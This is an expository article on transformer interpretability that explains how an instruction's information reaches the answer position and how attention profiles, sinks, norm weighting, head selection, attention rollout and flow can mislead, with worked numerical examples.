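# Which layers of a transformer carry an instruction: attention patterns and causal tests

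## How an instruction moves through a transformer

A transformer is the neural network behind nearly all current large language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation, with an encoder that processed the source sentence and a decoder that produced the translation. Most language models today keep only the decoder. Given a text, such a model computes the probability that each entry in its vocabulary comes next. To write a longer reply, it repeats this step, each time adding its last output to the text.

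People steer transformers by writing instructions into the text. The reply may begin a few words after the instruction or many pages later, and somewhere in the transformer's stack of layers, the computation must carry the instruction across that gap. Identifying the layers that do this requires knowing what can move between positions in the text and how.

### A small prompt, token by token

Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, wrote test prompts short enough to follow by hand. One of them, slightly simplified, runs:

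```
glyph: sigma
fruit: orange
Return the value of fruit.
Final answer only: one word.
Answer:
```

The right continuation is "orange". The prompt consists of content (the two-line record), an instruction, and a directive that sets the answer's format. Changing one word of the instruction, from "fruit" to "glyph", changes the right continuation to "sigma". Neither version requires outside knowledge.

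Software first splits the text into tokens. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that these can be whole words or smaller pieces of words. Punctuation marks and line breaks also count as tokens. The instruction is on the third line, and the tokens in that line are the instruction tokens. In a deployed chatbot, many of the instructions are in a system prompt, which the developer places at the start of the context, before the user's message. The last token of the prompt, here the colon after "Answer", is the answer position, where the model predicts the first token of the output.

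Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token and its position. The vector had 512 entries in the original transformer and has tens of thousands in some large models. It then passes through 12 layers in a small model and 96 or more in a large one (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Each part computes a new vector of the same length and adds it to the old one.

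This running sum is the residual stream, and there is one at every token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so a late layer can use what an early layer wrote. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

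In the example, the residual stream at the answer position initially represents a colon. By the last layer, it has to represent something that lets the model predict "orange". The final step takes the vector from that position alone, multiplies it by a matrix to get one score per vocabulary entry, and turns the scores into probabilities. So the word "fruit" in the third line can affect the first output token only if its influence has reached the colon's residual stream by the last layer.

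### What an attention head computes

The feed-forward part cannot bring it there. It applies the same small network to each position separately,

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = g(x W_{\text{in}})\, W_{\text{out}},$$

where $x$ is the stream at one position, $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are learned matrices and $g$ is a simple non-linear function. What it computes at "fruit" stays at "fruit". Attention is the only component of a layer that takes in information from other positions, as Jurafsky and Martin point out.

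The attention part of each layer has several heads that work in parallel, eight in the original design. When researchers say that a head at one position "reads" from another, they mean two separate computations.

The head first chooses where to read. From the stream $x_i$ at its own position it computes a query, $q_i = x_i W_Q$, and from the stream at each position $j$ that it may read it computes a key, $k_j = x_j W_K$. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ come from training. A query and a key that match well give a high score, $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the two vectors and the division keeps the scores in a manageable range. A function named softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

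$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

Each weight lies between 0 and 1, and the weights of one head at one position sum to 1. In a made-up example, a head at the answer position can attend to only four tokens: "fruit" in the instruction with a score of 3, "orange" with 1, and "sigma" and "word" with 0 each. The weights are about 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04. If the score of "orange" rises to 3, the weight on "fruit" falls to 0.48, even though the score of "fruit" is still 3. When no token is useful to a head, its weights must still sum to 1, and the weight often goes to the first token of the text (an attention sink).

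The second computation settles what the head copies. The value matrix $W_V$ picks out part of the information in each stream, and the output matrix $W_O$ puts it into the form in which the head adds it to its own position:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

The query and key matrices affect this step only through the attention weights. These weights are the proportions in which a head mixes information from the positions it reads, but they don't show what that information is. A head that gives "fruit" a weight of 0.81 might copy the identity of the word, only the fact that it is a noun, or a vector too small to make a difference.

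Both sums stop at $j = i$ because a decoder's mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity. This makes the weights of those positions exactly zero, so information flows only from left to right. In the example, the record comes before the instruction, so the streams at "sigma" and "orange" are identical in every layer whichever field the instruction names. The request can affect only the positions after the word "fruit" in the third line: the full stop, the format directive, "Answer" and the colon. A system prompt, by contrast, comes before the conversation, so every token of the conversation can attend to it.

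### Two routes to the answer position

The simplest way for the request to reach the colon is a direct read, in which an attention head at the answer position attends to "fruit" in some layer and copies information from it.

The other way is through a relay token, which absorbs the instruction first. Later positions then read the instruction from it. For example, a head at the token "Answer" attends to "fruit" in an early layer and writes the result into that token's stream. Some layers later, a head at the colon attends to "Answer". The colon's stream then contains the request, even though no head at the colon attended to the instruction itself.

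The algebra of a stripped-down model shows both routes side by side. Take two layers with one head each and no feed-forward part, and write $W^1$ and $W^2$ for the combined value and output matrices of the two heads. After the second layer the stream at the answer position $n$ is

$$x_n + \sum_j a^1_{nj}\, x_j W^1 + \sum_j a^2_{nj}\, x_j W^2 + \sum_k \sum_j a^2_{nk}\, a^1_{kj}\, x_j W^1 W^2$$

The first term is the colon itself. The two single sums cover the tokens it attends to directly in layer 1 and in layer 2. The double sum contains the relays, in which position $k$ attends to token $j$ in layer 1 and the colon attends to $k$ in layer 2. If "Answer" gives "fruit" a weight of 0.6 in layer 1 and the colon gives "Answer" a weight of 0.5 in layer 2, the chained weight is 0.3, even if the colon gives "fruit" zero weight in layer 2.

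Elhage and colleagues call such a chain of two heads a virtual attention head, which has its own attention pattern and copying matrix. A model with 12 layers of 8 heads has 96 heads, but 4,224 ways to chain two heads from different layers and 112,640 ways to chain three. The architecture permits these chains, but it takes experiments to find out whether a model makes much use of them.

The layout of the prompt determines which tokens could serve as relays. The full stop that ends an instruction is an obvious candidate, since it is the first position from which a head can read the whole instruction. Whether a read from this position counts as direct or relayed depends on whether the researcher treats the full stop as part of the instruction. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) study this position in prompts that put the instruction before the material it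 applies to. They ask whether a model processes an instruction eagerly, building a digest of it before the material arrives, or just in time, along with the material or after it. An eager model would leave this digest where later positions could read it.

Chat models add more tokens that could carry the instruction, because software wraps each message in a fixed template. In *Lend Me Your Eyes* (2026), the user's message to a Qwen3 model ends with the instruction and the sentence "Answer in one word." The template then adds a marker that ends the user's turn, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and an empty pair of tags where the model's reasoning would otherwise go. The answer position is the line break after those tags. These template tokens contain no information about the task themselves, but each can attend to the instruction and pass information from it to later tokens.

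Relays and feed-forward networks both allow a layer to matter for an instruction without putting any attention weight on it. Once information about the request has reached the colon, a feed-forward network can transform it there, and attention weights won't show that change. Elhage and colleagues estimate that feed-forward networks hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

One head's output can also affect where a later head attends. Suppose that layer 10 has copied the request for "fruit" to the colon, and that an early head has copied the field name "fruit" from the second line of the record to the neighbouring token "orange". In layer 15, a head at the colon forms its query from a stream that now contains the request. The key at "orange" contains the matching field name, so the score is high and the head copies "orange". The layer numbers are invented, and this is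 only one way a model could solve the prompt. In this version, the instruction has its decisive effect in layer 15, where all the visible attention falls on the record.

The reverse can also happen. The word "fruit" in the instruction comes after the record, so a head at that position can find the matching field and copy "orange" there. If the colon position then attends to "fruit" in a late layer, a plot will show attention to the instruction even though the head is moving the answer.

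### Looking, decoding and depending

People who ask which layers carry an instruction may have any of three questions in mind. The first is at which layers the heads at the answer position attend to the instruction tokens. The second is at which layers and positions the instruction can be decoded from the residual stream. The third is at which layers disturbing the instruction's path would change the answer.

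Researchers use three kinds of study to trace an instruction through a transformer, and each answers a different question. Attention studies measure the attention weights on the instruction tokens at each layer, which shows which layers attend to the instruction. Probing studies train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recover the instruction from the residual stream, which shows where it can be decoded. Intervention studies show where the output depends on the instruction. They block attention (knockout), remove a component (ablation) or copy in a state from another prompt (activation patching), then measure the change in the output. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes these methods in detail.

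The answers can differ, even for the five-line prompt. A probe at the word "fruit" in the instruction can succeed from the first layer because it can read the token's own vector, but this doesn't show whether the request has moved to any other position. A probe at the colon is more informative. But the residual stream keeps what a layer has added until another layer cancels it, so the probe may keep succeeding for twenty layers when only one of them uses the request. An intervention can establish that the answer depends on layer 15 without showing whether that layer brought in the request, transformed it or used it to find "orange".

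The difference matters in practice when a model ignores its system prompt. Suppose a developer writes "reply only in French" at the start of the context, the user pastes in ten pages of English, and the model replies in English. The instruction may never have reached the answer position in usable form, or it may have arrived intact but been outweighed by the English text when the later layers determined the first word. Strengthening attention to the system prompt is a plausible fix for the first problem but a doubtful one for the second, for which further training looks more promising. A probe at the answer position can help tell the two apart, and an intervention can test the diagnosis.

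Attention weights alone are a poor guide to whether a model is still using an instruction. The answer position may give the system prompt very little weight because the model has lost the instruction, or because the user's tokens could already have picked it up and the answer position gets it from them. Bigoulaeva and colleagues argue that knowing the mechanism would let developers diagnose whether a model has really acquired the ability to follow instructions for a given task, and what kinds of further training, if any, that ability requires.

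## Averaging attention over heads and layers

An attention profile shows one number per layer. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers of 32 heads. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, each of these 1,024 heads computes 500,500 attention weights, one for every pair of a position and a token it may attend to. Researchers reduce these roughly 512 million weights to 32 values in several steps. Each step discards information, and a different choice at one of them can move the peak of the profile to another layer.

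### From attention matrices to a profile

The attention weights of one head form a matrix, with a row for each position and a column for each token it attends to. Researchers often keep only the row for the answer position $n$, which contains the weights $a^{\ell h}_{nj}$ that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to each token $j$. The discarded rows include those of the relay tokens, so the profile can't show where a relay absorbed the instruction.

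Averaging over many rows would keep the relays, but it adds a position effect. Suppose a 20-token system prompt opens a 100-token prompt and every head spreads its weight evenly. Position 21 can attend to 21 tokens, 20 of them in the system prompt, so the system prompt receives 0.95 of its attention weight. At the answer position, the share is 0.20. The average over positions 21 to 100 is about 0.40, although no head weights system-prompt tokens more heavily than other tokens. For the same reason, the system prompt's share shrinks as a reply gets longer.

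The next step adds up the weights on the set $S$ of instruction tokens to get the attention mass of each head:

$$m^{\ell h}_S = \sum_{j \in S} a^{\ell h}_{nj}$$

The sum no longer shows which token received the weight. In "Return the value of fruit.", a total weight of 0.5 could fall on "fruit", "the" or the full stop.

The researcher then pools the $H$ heads of a layer. The usual rules are the mean, the maximum and the mean of the $k$ heads with the largest mass, a set written $T_k$ here:

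$$M^{\ell}_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h} m^{\ell h}_S, \qquad M^{\ell}_{\max} = \max_h\, m^{\ell h}_S, \qquad M^{\ell}_{\text{top-}k} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{h \in T_k} m^{\ell h}_S$$

The mean over heads doesn't show how much attention each head puts on the instruction. A layer in which one head puts 0.90 on the instruction and the other 31 put 0.02 each has the same mean as a layer in which all 32 heads put 0.0475 on it.

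| Pooling rule | One head at 0.90, 31 at 0.02 | 32 heads at 0.0475 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| Top 4 | 0.24 | 0.0475 |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.0475 |

The first layer may contain a head that attends mainly to the instruction, but the mean over heads is the same for both layers. The maximum shows that head's attention but leaves out the other 31 heads. It also tends to rise with the number of heads, since the largest of 128 fluctuating values usually exceeds the largest of 32, so it is a poor basis for comparing models of different widths.

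The pooling rule can reverse the order of two layers. If the two heads of one layer have masses of 0.8 and 0, and those of the next layer have 0.5 each, the second layer ranks higher by the mean, but the first ranks higher by the maximum. *Diffusion Instruction Tuning* (2025) describes four combinations, with a mean or a maximum over heads and a mean or a maximum over layers, for models that process both images and text. In its experiments, learned ways of combining the weights worked better than these fixed rules. But the experiments measured how well a model performed after training with each method, which doesn't show which rule describes a model most accurately.

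Long segments collect more mass than short ones simply because they have more tokens. Dividing by the number of tokens $|S|$ corrects for this, and multiplying by the prompt length $n$ makes the result easier to read:

$$E^{\ell}_S = \frac{M^{\ell}_S / |S|}{1/n}$$

A value of 1 means that the segment's share of the attention equals its share of the tokens. Suppose a 20-token instruction has a mass of 0.10 and a 400-token document has 0.80. The document has eight times the mass, but the instruction gets two and a half times as much per token. A paper that reports only one of these comparisons can leave the wrong impression. Length normalisation also discards the total and penalises wordy instructions. If the heads attend only to the word "French", adding a polite phrase to the instruction lowers its score even though the heads still attend only to that word.

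Finally, some papers average the layers in groups:

$$M^{G}_S = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{\ell \in G} M^{\ell}_S$$

where $G$ is, for example, the first, middle or last third of the layers. This flattens narrow peaks and makes the result depend on where the groups begin. In a 36-layer model with a mass of 0.65 in layer 12 and 0.05 in every other layer, the early third averages 0.10 and the other two 0.05. If the peak were one layer later, the same paper would report that the middle layers attend most to the instruction.

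### Attention sinks

The first token of the prompt can distort all of these numbers. In the 100-token prompt with its 20-token system prompt, if a head puts 0.70 of its attention on the first token and spreads the remaining 0.30 evenly over the other 99, the system prompt's mass is about 0.76, and the head appears to specialise in it. Dropping the first token and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1 reduces the mass to 19/99, or about 0.19, which is the system prompt's share of the remaining tokens. The length-normalised score falls from 3.8 to 1.

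Attention sinks this strong are common. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, measured the attention on the first token in a model that they had trained. It averaged 46.7% across layers and reached 83% in layer 21. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, counted the heads that form a sink, using a measure from earlier work:

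$$\text{sink rate} = \frac{1}{LH} \sum_{\ell, h} \mathbf{1}\left( \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} a^{\ell h}_{i1} > \epsilon \right)$$

A head counts as a sink if its attention weight on the first token, averaged over all $T$ positions, exceeds the threshold $\epsilon$. With a threshold of 0.8, 46% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B are sinks, compared with 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. Multiplying the share of sink heads by 0.8 gives a lower limit on the share of attention that goes to the first token, which is about 63% for the 405B model.

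A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy can keep its output near zero only by putting its weight on a token with a very short value vector. Barbero and colleagues describe such a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise it attends to the beginning-of-sequence token, a marker that precedes the text. The apostrophe had the longest value vector and the marker the shortest.

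*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) gives a proof for an artificial task of this type, in which the model must output the average of the earlier tokens at a trigger position and zero everywhere else. A one-layer softmax transformer can bring its error close to zero only if it puts nearly all its attention on a fixed sink token at every non-trigger position. In a deeper transformer, at least one layer must form a sink at one or more of these positions. In the paper's experiments, models with ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to 1, solved the task without a sink.

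The causal mask helps explain why the sink is usually the first token. As *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out, every later position can attend to the first token, but the first token can attend only to itself. Attention therefore never brings information from other tokens into the first token's residual stream.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how Llama and Qwen models make such a token easy for heads to find. Early in the network, one or two blocks, mostly feed-forward ones, add extreme values to a few entries of the token's residual stream. Every later layer rescales the stream to a standard length before using it. Because the extreme entries are far larger than the others, the rescaled vector is nearly the same in every layer, and heads can learn queries that match it. Near the end of the network, other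 blocks cancel the extreme values. These values last from layer 2 to 31 of 32 in Llama 2 7B, and from layer 7 to the last two of 36 layers in Qwen3 8B.

This timing could produce differences between early, middle and late layers that are unrelated to instructions. If a model's heads begin to use the sink at layer 7, less attention remains for the other tokens from that layer on. The measured attention on a system prompt would then jump at layer 7 if the researcher counted the first token as part of the prompt, and drop if not.

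Researchers disagree about whether models need sinks. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks limit how much the tokens' streams blend. When they changed one word of a text, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread further through Gemma 7B without the beginning-of-sequence token than with it. In small models that they trained, sinks were almost absent with a training context of 128 tokens and became more common with longer contexts. Sun and colleagues report that they could suppress sinks without harming language modelling. Qiu and colleagues added a learned gate that multiplies each head's output by values between 0 and 1. The average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and performance improved. These findings are compatible if a model needs some way for a head to add very little, and a sink is one of several ways to do this.

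Gates also make profiles harder to compare. Tokens other than the first received about 53% of the attention in the ungated model and 95% in the gated one. An instruction could therefore receive almost twice as much attention in the gated model even if its share of the attention outside the first token were the same. A gate can also close on a head that attends only to the instruction, and the profile then counts attention that contributes nothing.

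In most prompts, a researcher can leave the first token out of the calculation without losing information about the instruction, because the mask prevents that token from attending to later tokens. Deleting the token from the prompt, however, can produce a profile of a model that no longer works properly. Barbero and colleagues trained small models with the beginning-of-sequence token always in first place. Without that token, the sink rate fell from 91% to almost zero, but the models' prediction error (the loss) rose from 2.69 to 7.56.

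Rescaling the weights that remain after excluding the first token can also mislead. Suppose an idle head puts 0.99 of its attention on the first token, 0.008 on the rest of the system prompt and 0.002 elsewhere. After rescaling, the system prompt's share is 0.80, so the idle head appears to specialize in the system prompt. Leaving the weights as they are avoids this, but a layer with many idle heads then scores low on every segment.

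Dropping the first token may not remove every sink, either. *Surgery* (2026) defines the sink token as the one that receives the most weight from other tokens, wherever it is in the input. It reports a strong sink in the first head of layer 32 of Llama3-8B-Instruct and a weak one in the first head of layer 1. *BOS Summary* (2026) reviews work on models that also process images, where sinks also form on image patches with little content. According to one analysis it cites, a sink can encode information about the whole scene. A sink in the middle of the input could encode information about everything before it, so researchers shouldn't assume it is empty.

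### Weighting attention by what a head copies

The apostrophe head suggests a more direct correction, which is to measure what each token contributes to the head's output. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.70 and another a weight of 0.05, and their transformed value vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 4. The first token contributes a vector of length 0.07 and the second a vector of length 0.20, so the second moves the residual stream almost three times as far despite having a fourteenth of the weight.

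Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring attention this way. For each head they transform a token's vector with the value and output matrices, $f^{h}(x) = (xW_V^h + b_V^h)W_O^h$, where $b_V^h$ is a learned constant. They then measure the length, or norm, of $a_{ij} f^h(x_j)$. For a whole layer, they first add up the vectors from all heads:

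$$N^{\ell}_{ij} = \left\| \sum_{h} a^{\ell h}_{ij}\, f^{\ell h}(x_j) \right\|$$

To get a profile of an instruction, a researcher can also sum the vectors over its tokens before taking the norm. The order matters because opposite vectors of equal size from two heads cancel when summed, even if each has a large norm. In models that rescale the residual stream before each layer, $x_j$ must be the rescaled vector.

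Kobayashi and colleagues tested the method on BERT, an encoder with 12 layers of 12 heads each, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Much of the attention weight went to punctuation and special tokens, including the separator that marks the end of a passage, but these tokens contributed little when measured by norm. The correlation between a token's weight and the length of its transformed vector was -0.69 for separators and -0.06 for ordinary tokens, so short vectors largely cancelled the high weights on separators.

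They also tested the method on a German-to-English translation model, using attention to guess which German word corresponds to each English word and comparing the guesses with a reference alignment. The lowest error rate of any layer was 29.8 with weights and 25.0 with norms.

However, a large norm doesn't show what a layer is doing. The layer with the largest average norm gave the best alignments for the English word the decoder had just read. But for the word the decoder was about to produce, the layer with the largest norm had an error rate of 83.0, compared with 41.4 for the best layer. A norm profile of an instruction has the same weakness, because it ignores the direction of the vectors and can't show whether any later layer uses them. Comparing layers also requires dividing each norm by the length of the residual stream at the answer position, because adding a vector of length 0.2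 changes a short stream much more than a long one.

The experiments covered one encoder and one type of translation model, neither of which follows free-form instructions. The short value vector in Gemma 7B suggests that a similar cancellation occurs in current decoders, but this evidence comes from one head.

### Choosing heads before averaging

Since many heads are idle at any given position, researchers sometimes average only the heads that seem relevant. The result then depends on how they choose them. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *HIPO*, trained models to comply with system prompts and looked for a change in attention afterwards. They compared Qwen3-1.7B before and after training on 200 prompts, using the weights at the answer position $q$. The distance of a token at position $k$, counted from 0, is

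$$d(k) = \frac{q-k}{q}$$

which is 1 for the first token and 0 for the answer position itself. They ranked the heads of each layer by expected distance, the average of $d(k)$ weighted by attention, and kept a fixed share from the top. From the selected heads they computed one average over all layers. In the original model, 0.64 of the attention fell on the most distant fifth of the prompt and 0.82 on the system prompt.

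These levels are partly circular, because heads that attend far back will show a large attention mass on distant tokens, and the system prompt is at the far end. If four heads have distant masses of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, their mean is 0.45. Selecting the two that attend furthest back raises the mean to 0.70 without any change in the model.

The criterion also favours heads that use the first token as a sink. In the 100-token example, the head with 0.70 of its weight on the first token and the rest spread evenly has an expected distance of 0.85. A head that splits its weight equally between the 20-token system prompt and the other 80 tokens has an expected distance of only 0.65, so it might fail a selection that the idle head would pass. Chen and colleagues don't report whether they excluded the first token or what share of the heads they kept.

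The change after training is less obviously circular than the levels. Attention on the system prompt rose from 0.8222 to 0.8272, and attention on the user's message fell from 0.0991 to 0.0951. If Chen and colleagues chose the heads in the original model and used the same ones for both models, some would have ranked high by chance, which would tend to work against an increase. If they selected heads separately in each model, an increase could appear without any overall shift. For example, if training changed the four heads above to 0.95, 0.55, 0.2 and 0.1, the mean of all four would still be 0.45, but the mean of the top two would rise from 0.70 to 0.75. The paper doesn't state which procedure they used.

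The choice of summary statistic also affects how large the change looks. The attention mass on the system prompt grew by 0.6%, but the reported ratio of system to user attention grew by about 5%, from 9.2 to 9.7. Dividing the two average masses in the original model gives 8.3 instead of 9.2, which suggests that Chen and colleagues averaged the ratios of individual prompts. An average of ratios gives heavy weight to prompts in which the user's message gets very little attention. Chen and colleagues caution that attention weights aren't strict causal proof.

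A researcher can avoid most of the circularity by choosing heads on one set of prompts and measuring them on another, using the same heads in every model compared. Removing sinks first is just as important, because a sink head will rank high on both sets. The selection criterion should also differ from the reported measurement. For example, a researcher could select the heads that respond most when the instruction's wording changes, then report how far back they attend.

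### What a paper has to report

Readers can interpret a profile only if they could recompute it. A paper should therefore report:

- the query position, and exactly which tokens count as the instruction, including any template markers and punctuation
- the rule for pooling heads, with a plot of every head in every layer so that readers can try another rule
- the mass on the first token and any other sinks in each layer, and the profile with and without them, before and after rescaling
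- the value that an even spread of attention would give, for each segment and prompt length
- how the researchers selected heads, how many they kept, and whether they used the same heads and prompts throughout
- the boundaries of any layer groups, and how much the result varies between prompts

Even a complete list doesn't show how much of the profile is due to the instruction and how much to its position in the prompt. To separate the two, a researcher can run a control that replaces the instruction with neutral text of the same length, in the same position, and compute the profile again. If the two curves have the same peak, it is probably due to the tokens' position rather than the instruction's content.

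## Tracing attention through several layers

An attention profile treats every layer as if its heads attended to the words of the prompt, which is accurate only for the first layer. From the second layer on, the residual stream at each position already mixes information from several tokens, and any of these positions could pass on information from the instruction.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, saw a sign of this in a six-layer encoder, where the attention weights above layer three were nearly uniform and formed no pattern they could interpret. They proposed two methods, attention rollout and attention flow, which use only the attention weights to convert attention between streams into attention to the original tokens.

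### Attention rollout

Rollout starts by averaging the heads of each layer into one matrix $\bar{A}^{\ell}$. To account for the old stream, which each position keeps, Abnar and Zuidema add the identity matrix $\mathrm{Id}$ and rescale the rows to sum to 1, which gives each part a weight of one half. They then multiply the matrices of all layers up to the one of interest:

$$\hat{A}^{\ell} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bar{A}^{\ell} + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Id}, \qquad R^{\ell} = \hat{A}^{\ell}\,\hat{A}^{\ell-1}\cdots\hat{A}^{1}$$

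The entry $R^{\ell}_{ij}$ estimates what share of the stream at position $i$, after layer $\ell$, came from token $j$.

This example uses a prompt of three tokens: an instruction I, a content token C and the answer position Z. The rows below show how each token distributes its attention in layer 1, and how Z distributes its attention in layer 2.

| Row | to I | to C | to Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, I | 1 | 0 | 0 |
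| Layer 1, C | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Layer 1, Z | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Layer 2, Z | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

In layer 2, Z gives the instruction a weight of only 0.05. After mixing with the identity, the layer 1 rows of C and Z become [0.3, 0.7, 0] and [0.05, 0.15, 0.8], and the layer 2 row of Z becomes [0.025, 0.375, 0.6]. The rollout from Z to I adds up three paths:

$$0.025 \times 1 + 0.375 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.05 = 0.1675$$

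The middle term, 0.1125, passes through C, which acts as a relay token. The last term comes from Z's own attention to the instruction in layer 1. The same calculation gives C a share of 0.3525 and Z itself 0.48, so the three shares sum to 1.

The result depends heavily on the mixing weight. Without the identity matrix, the share of I would be 0.52. If attention were weighted 0.2 and the old stream 0.8, the share would be about 0.045. The attention weights don't show which mixture is right.

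### Attention flow

Attention flow uses the same mixed weights but treats each as the capacity of a pipe. An input token's score is the largest amount that could flow between it and the chosen position without exceeding any capacity. A single path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. From Z to I, the direct path can carry 0.025, the path through C can carry 0.3, and the path that stays at Z until layer 1 can carry 0.05, for a total of 0.375.

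These three paths have no pipe in common, so their capacities add up. In deeper networks, paths overlap, so the calculation requires a maximum-flow algorithm. Flow scores aren't shares of a total and needn't sum to 1. In the example, C gets 0.525 and Z gets 0.6, and the three scores add up to 1.5.

The two methods differ most on long paths. A chain of ten links with a weight of 0.5 each contributes about 0.001 to rollout but can carry a flow of 0.5. Flow also takes much more computation. For $d$ layers and $n$ tokens, Abnar and Zuidema give computation that grows as $dn^2$ for rollout and $d^2n^4$ for flow, or about 32 million and $10^{15}$ with 32 layers and 1,000 tokens.

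### How well the scores matched the model's behaviour

Abnar and Zuidema trained their encoder to predict whether the verb following a phrase such as "the key to the cabinets" should be singular or plural. It had eight heads per layer and answered correctly 96% of the time. On 2,000 test sentences, they replaced each token in turn with an "unknown" marker and measured how much the probability of the correct class changed. They named this measure blank-out and compared its ranking of the tokens with the rankings from attention.

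In the last layer, the average rank correlation with blank-out was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The correlations with the size of the input gradients, another measure of importance, were 0.46, 0.54 and 0.61. But raw attention in layer 1 already had a correlation of 0.69 with blank-out, so on this task rollout mostly recovered a ranking that was visible in the first layer and obscured in later ones.

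The advantage nearly vanished in DistilBERT, a small pretrained encoder that they used to classify the sentiment of 100 sentences. The last-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14. Their other evidence from a pretrained model is two sentences in which BERT chose a pronoun. Flow matched the model's choice in both sentences, and rollout matched it in one.

Averaging the heads is a further simplification. *GMAR* (Jo, Jang and Park, 2025) instead weights each head by the size of its gradient. This improved on plain rollout in all four of the paper's measures, but the paper tested it on only one image classifier.

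### Why the first token absorbs everything

All of these encoders let every token attend to every other. In a decoder, the first token can attend only to itself, so its row of attention weights is [1, 0, 0, …] in every layer. If we trace the weights down from the answer position, each step either stays at the same token or moves to an earlier one, and a path that reaches the first token stays there through the remaining layers.

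In the example, C keeps 0.7 in layer 1 and passes 0.3 to the token before it. If it did the same in each of 16 layers, it would keep $0.7^{16}$, or about 0.003, and the first token would receive the rest. Attention sinks speed up this shift toward the first token. If every position gives the first token 0.4 of its attention, all other tokens together retain only $0.8^{16}$, or about 3%, of the rollout after 16 layers.

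Hou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, give a short general proof for attention without the identity mix. Softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, so they assume that every allowed attention weight is at least a small number $\epsilon$. Each layer then multiplies the share that didn't come from the first token by at most $1-\epsilon$, so after $L$ layers the first token's share is at least $1-(1-\epsilon)^L$. For $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 32 layers, this lower bound is about 0.97.

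Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that attention traced through the layers shrinks faster for later tokens than for earlier ones. Restricting each token to a window of recent tokens slows this decline but doesn't stop it. If the mask lets the first $K$ tokens attend to one another, attention concentrates on those $K$ tokens as a group.

Long before the collapse is complete, tokens near the start have a large advantage. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) works out the case in which every position spreads its attention evenly and no identity mix slows the drift. After $H$ layers, the density of influence at a point $x$ of the prompt, counted from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, is

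$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

Integrating this from 0 to 0.2 gives the share of traced attention that goes to a system prompt occupying the first fifth of the text. This share is 0.20 after one layer, 0.52 after two, 0.78 after three and 0.92 after four, even though no head in the calculation gives the system prompt extra weight. Averaging each layer's attention with the identity matrix only delays the effect, because 32 such layers contain about as much attention as 16 layers without the averaging.

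A high rollout score for a system prompt is therefore not evidence that the model uses it. Leaving the first token out of the final sum removes that token's share, but the scores still drift towards the tokens right after it. Abnar and Zuidema foresaw the problem and advised normalising for the number of tokens each position can attend to, though they didn't work out a procedure. At a minimum, a researcher can compare the rollout with one computed from evenly spread attention.

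Rollouts of real models look much as the theory predicts. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) plots them for six models, three of them decoders. The attention mass is concentrated on a few unimportant tokens, and the plots for different texts are hard to tell apart.

### Measuring how much attention adds

The assumption that attention supplies half of each stream turns out to be a large part of the problem. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, replace it with a weight $\lambda_\ell$ that they measure in each layer. If $X$ is the stream before the attention part and $U$ is what attention adds, then

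$$\lambda_\ell = \frac{\|X+U\| + \|U\| - \|X\|}{2\,\|X+U\|}$$

Suppose $X$ has a length of 10 and attention adds a vector of length 1 at a right angle to it. The formula gives a weight of about 0.05. With this weight in every layer, C would keep 0.97 of itself per layer, and 0.61 after 16 layers instead of 0.003.

The test covered ten decoders with 3 to 176 billion parameters, using 256-token prompts. For each model, a curve of how strongly the predicted next token responds to small changes at each input position, averaged over many texts, was compared with the curves from three versions of rollout. The distance between two curves is the average shift needed to turn one into the other, as a fraction of the prompt's length. Over the ten models and three text collections, the mean distance was 0.62 with attention alone, 0.60 with the half-and-half mix and 0.09 with measured weights. Checking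 against blank-out gave similar results.

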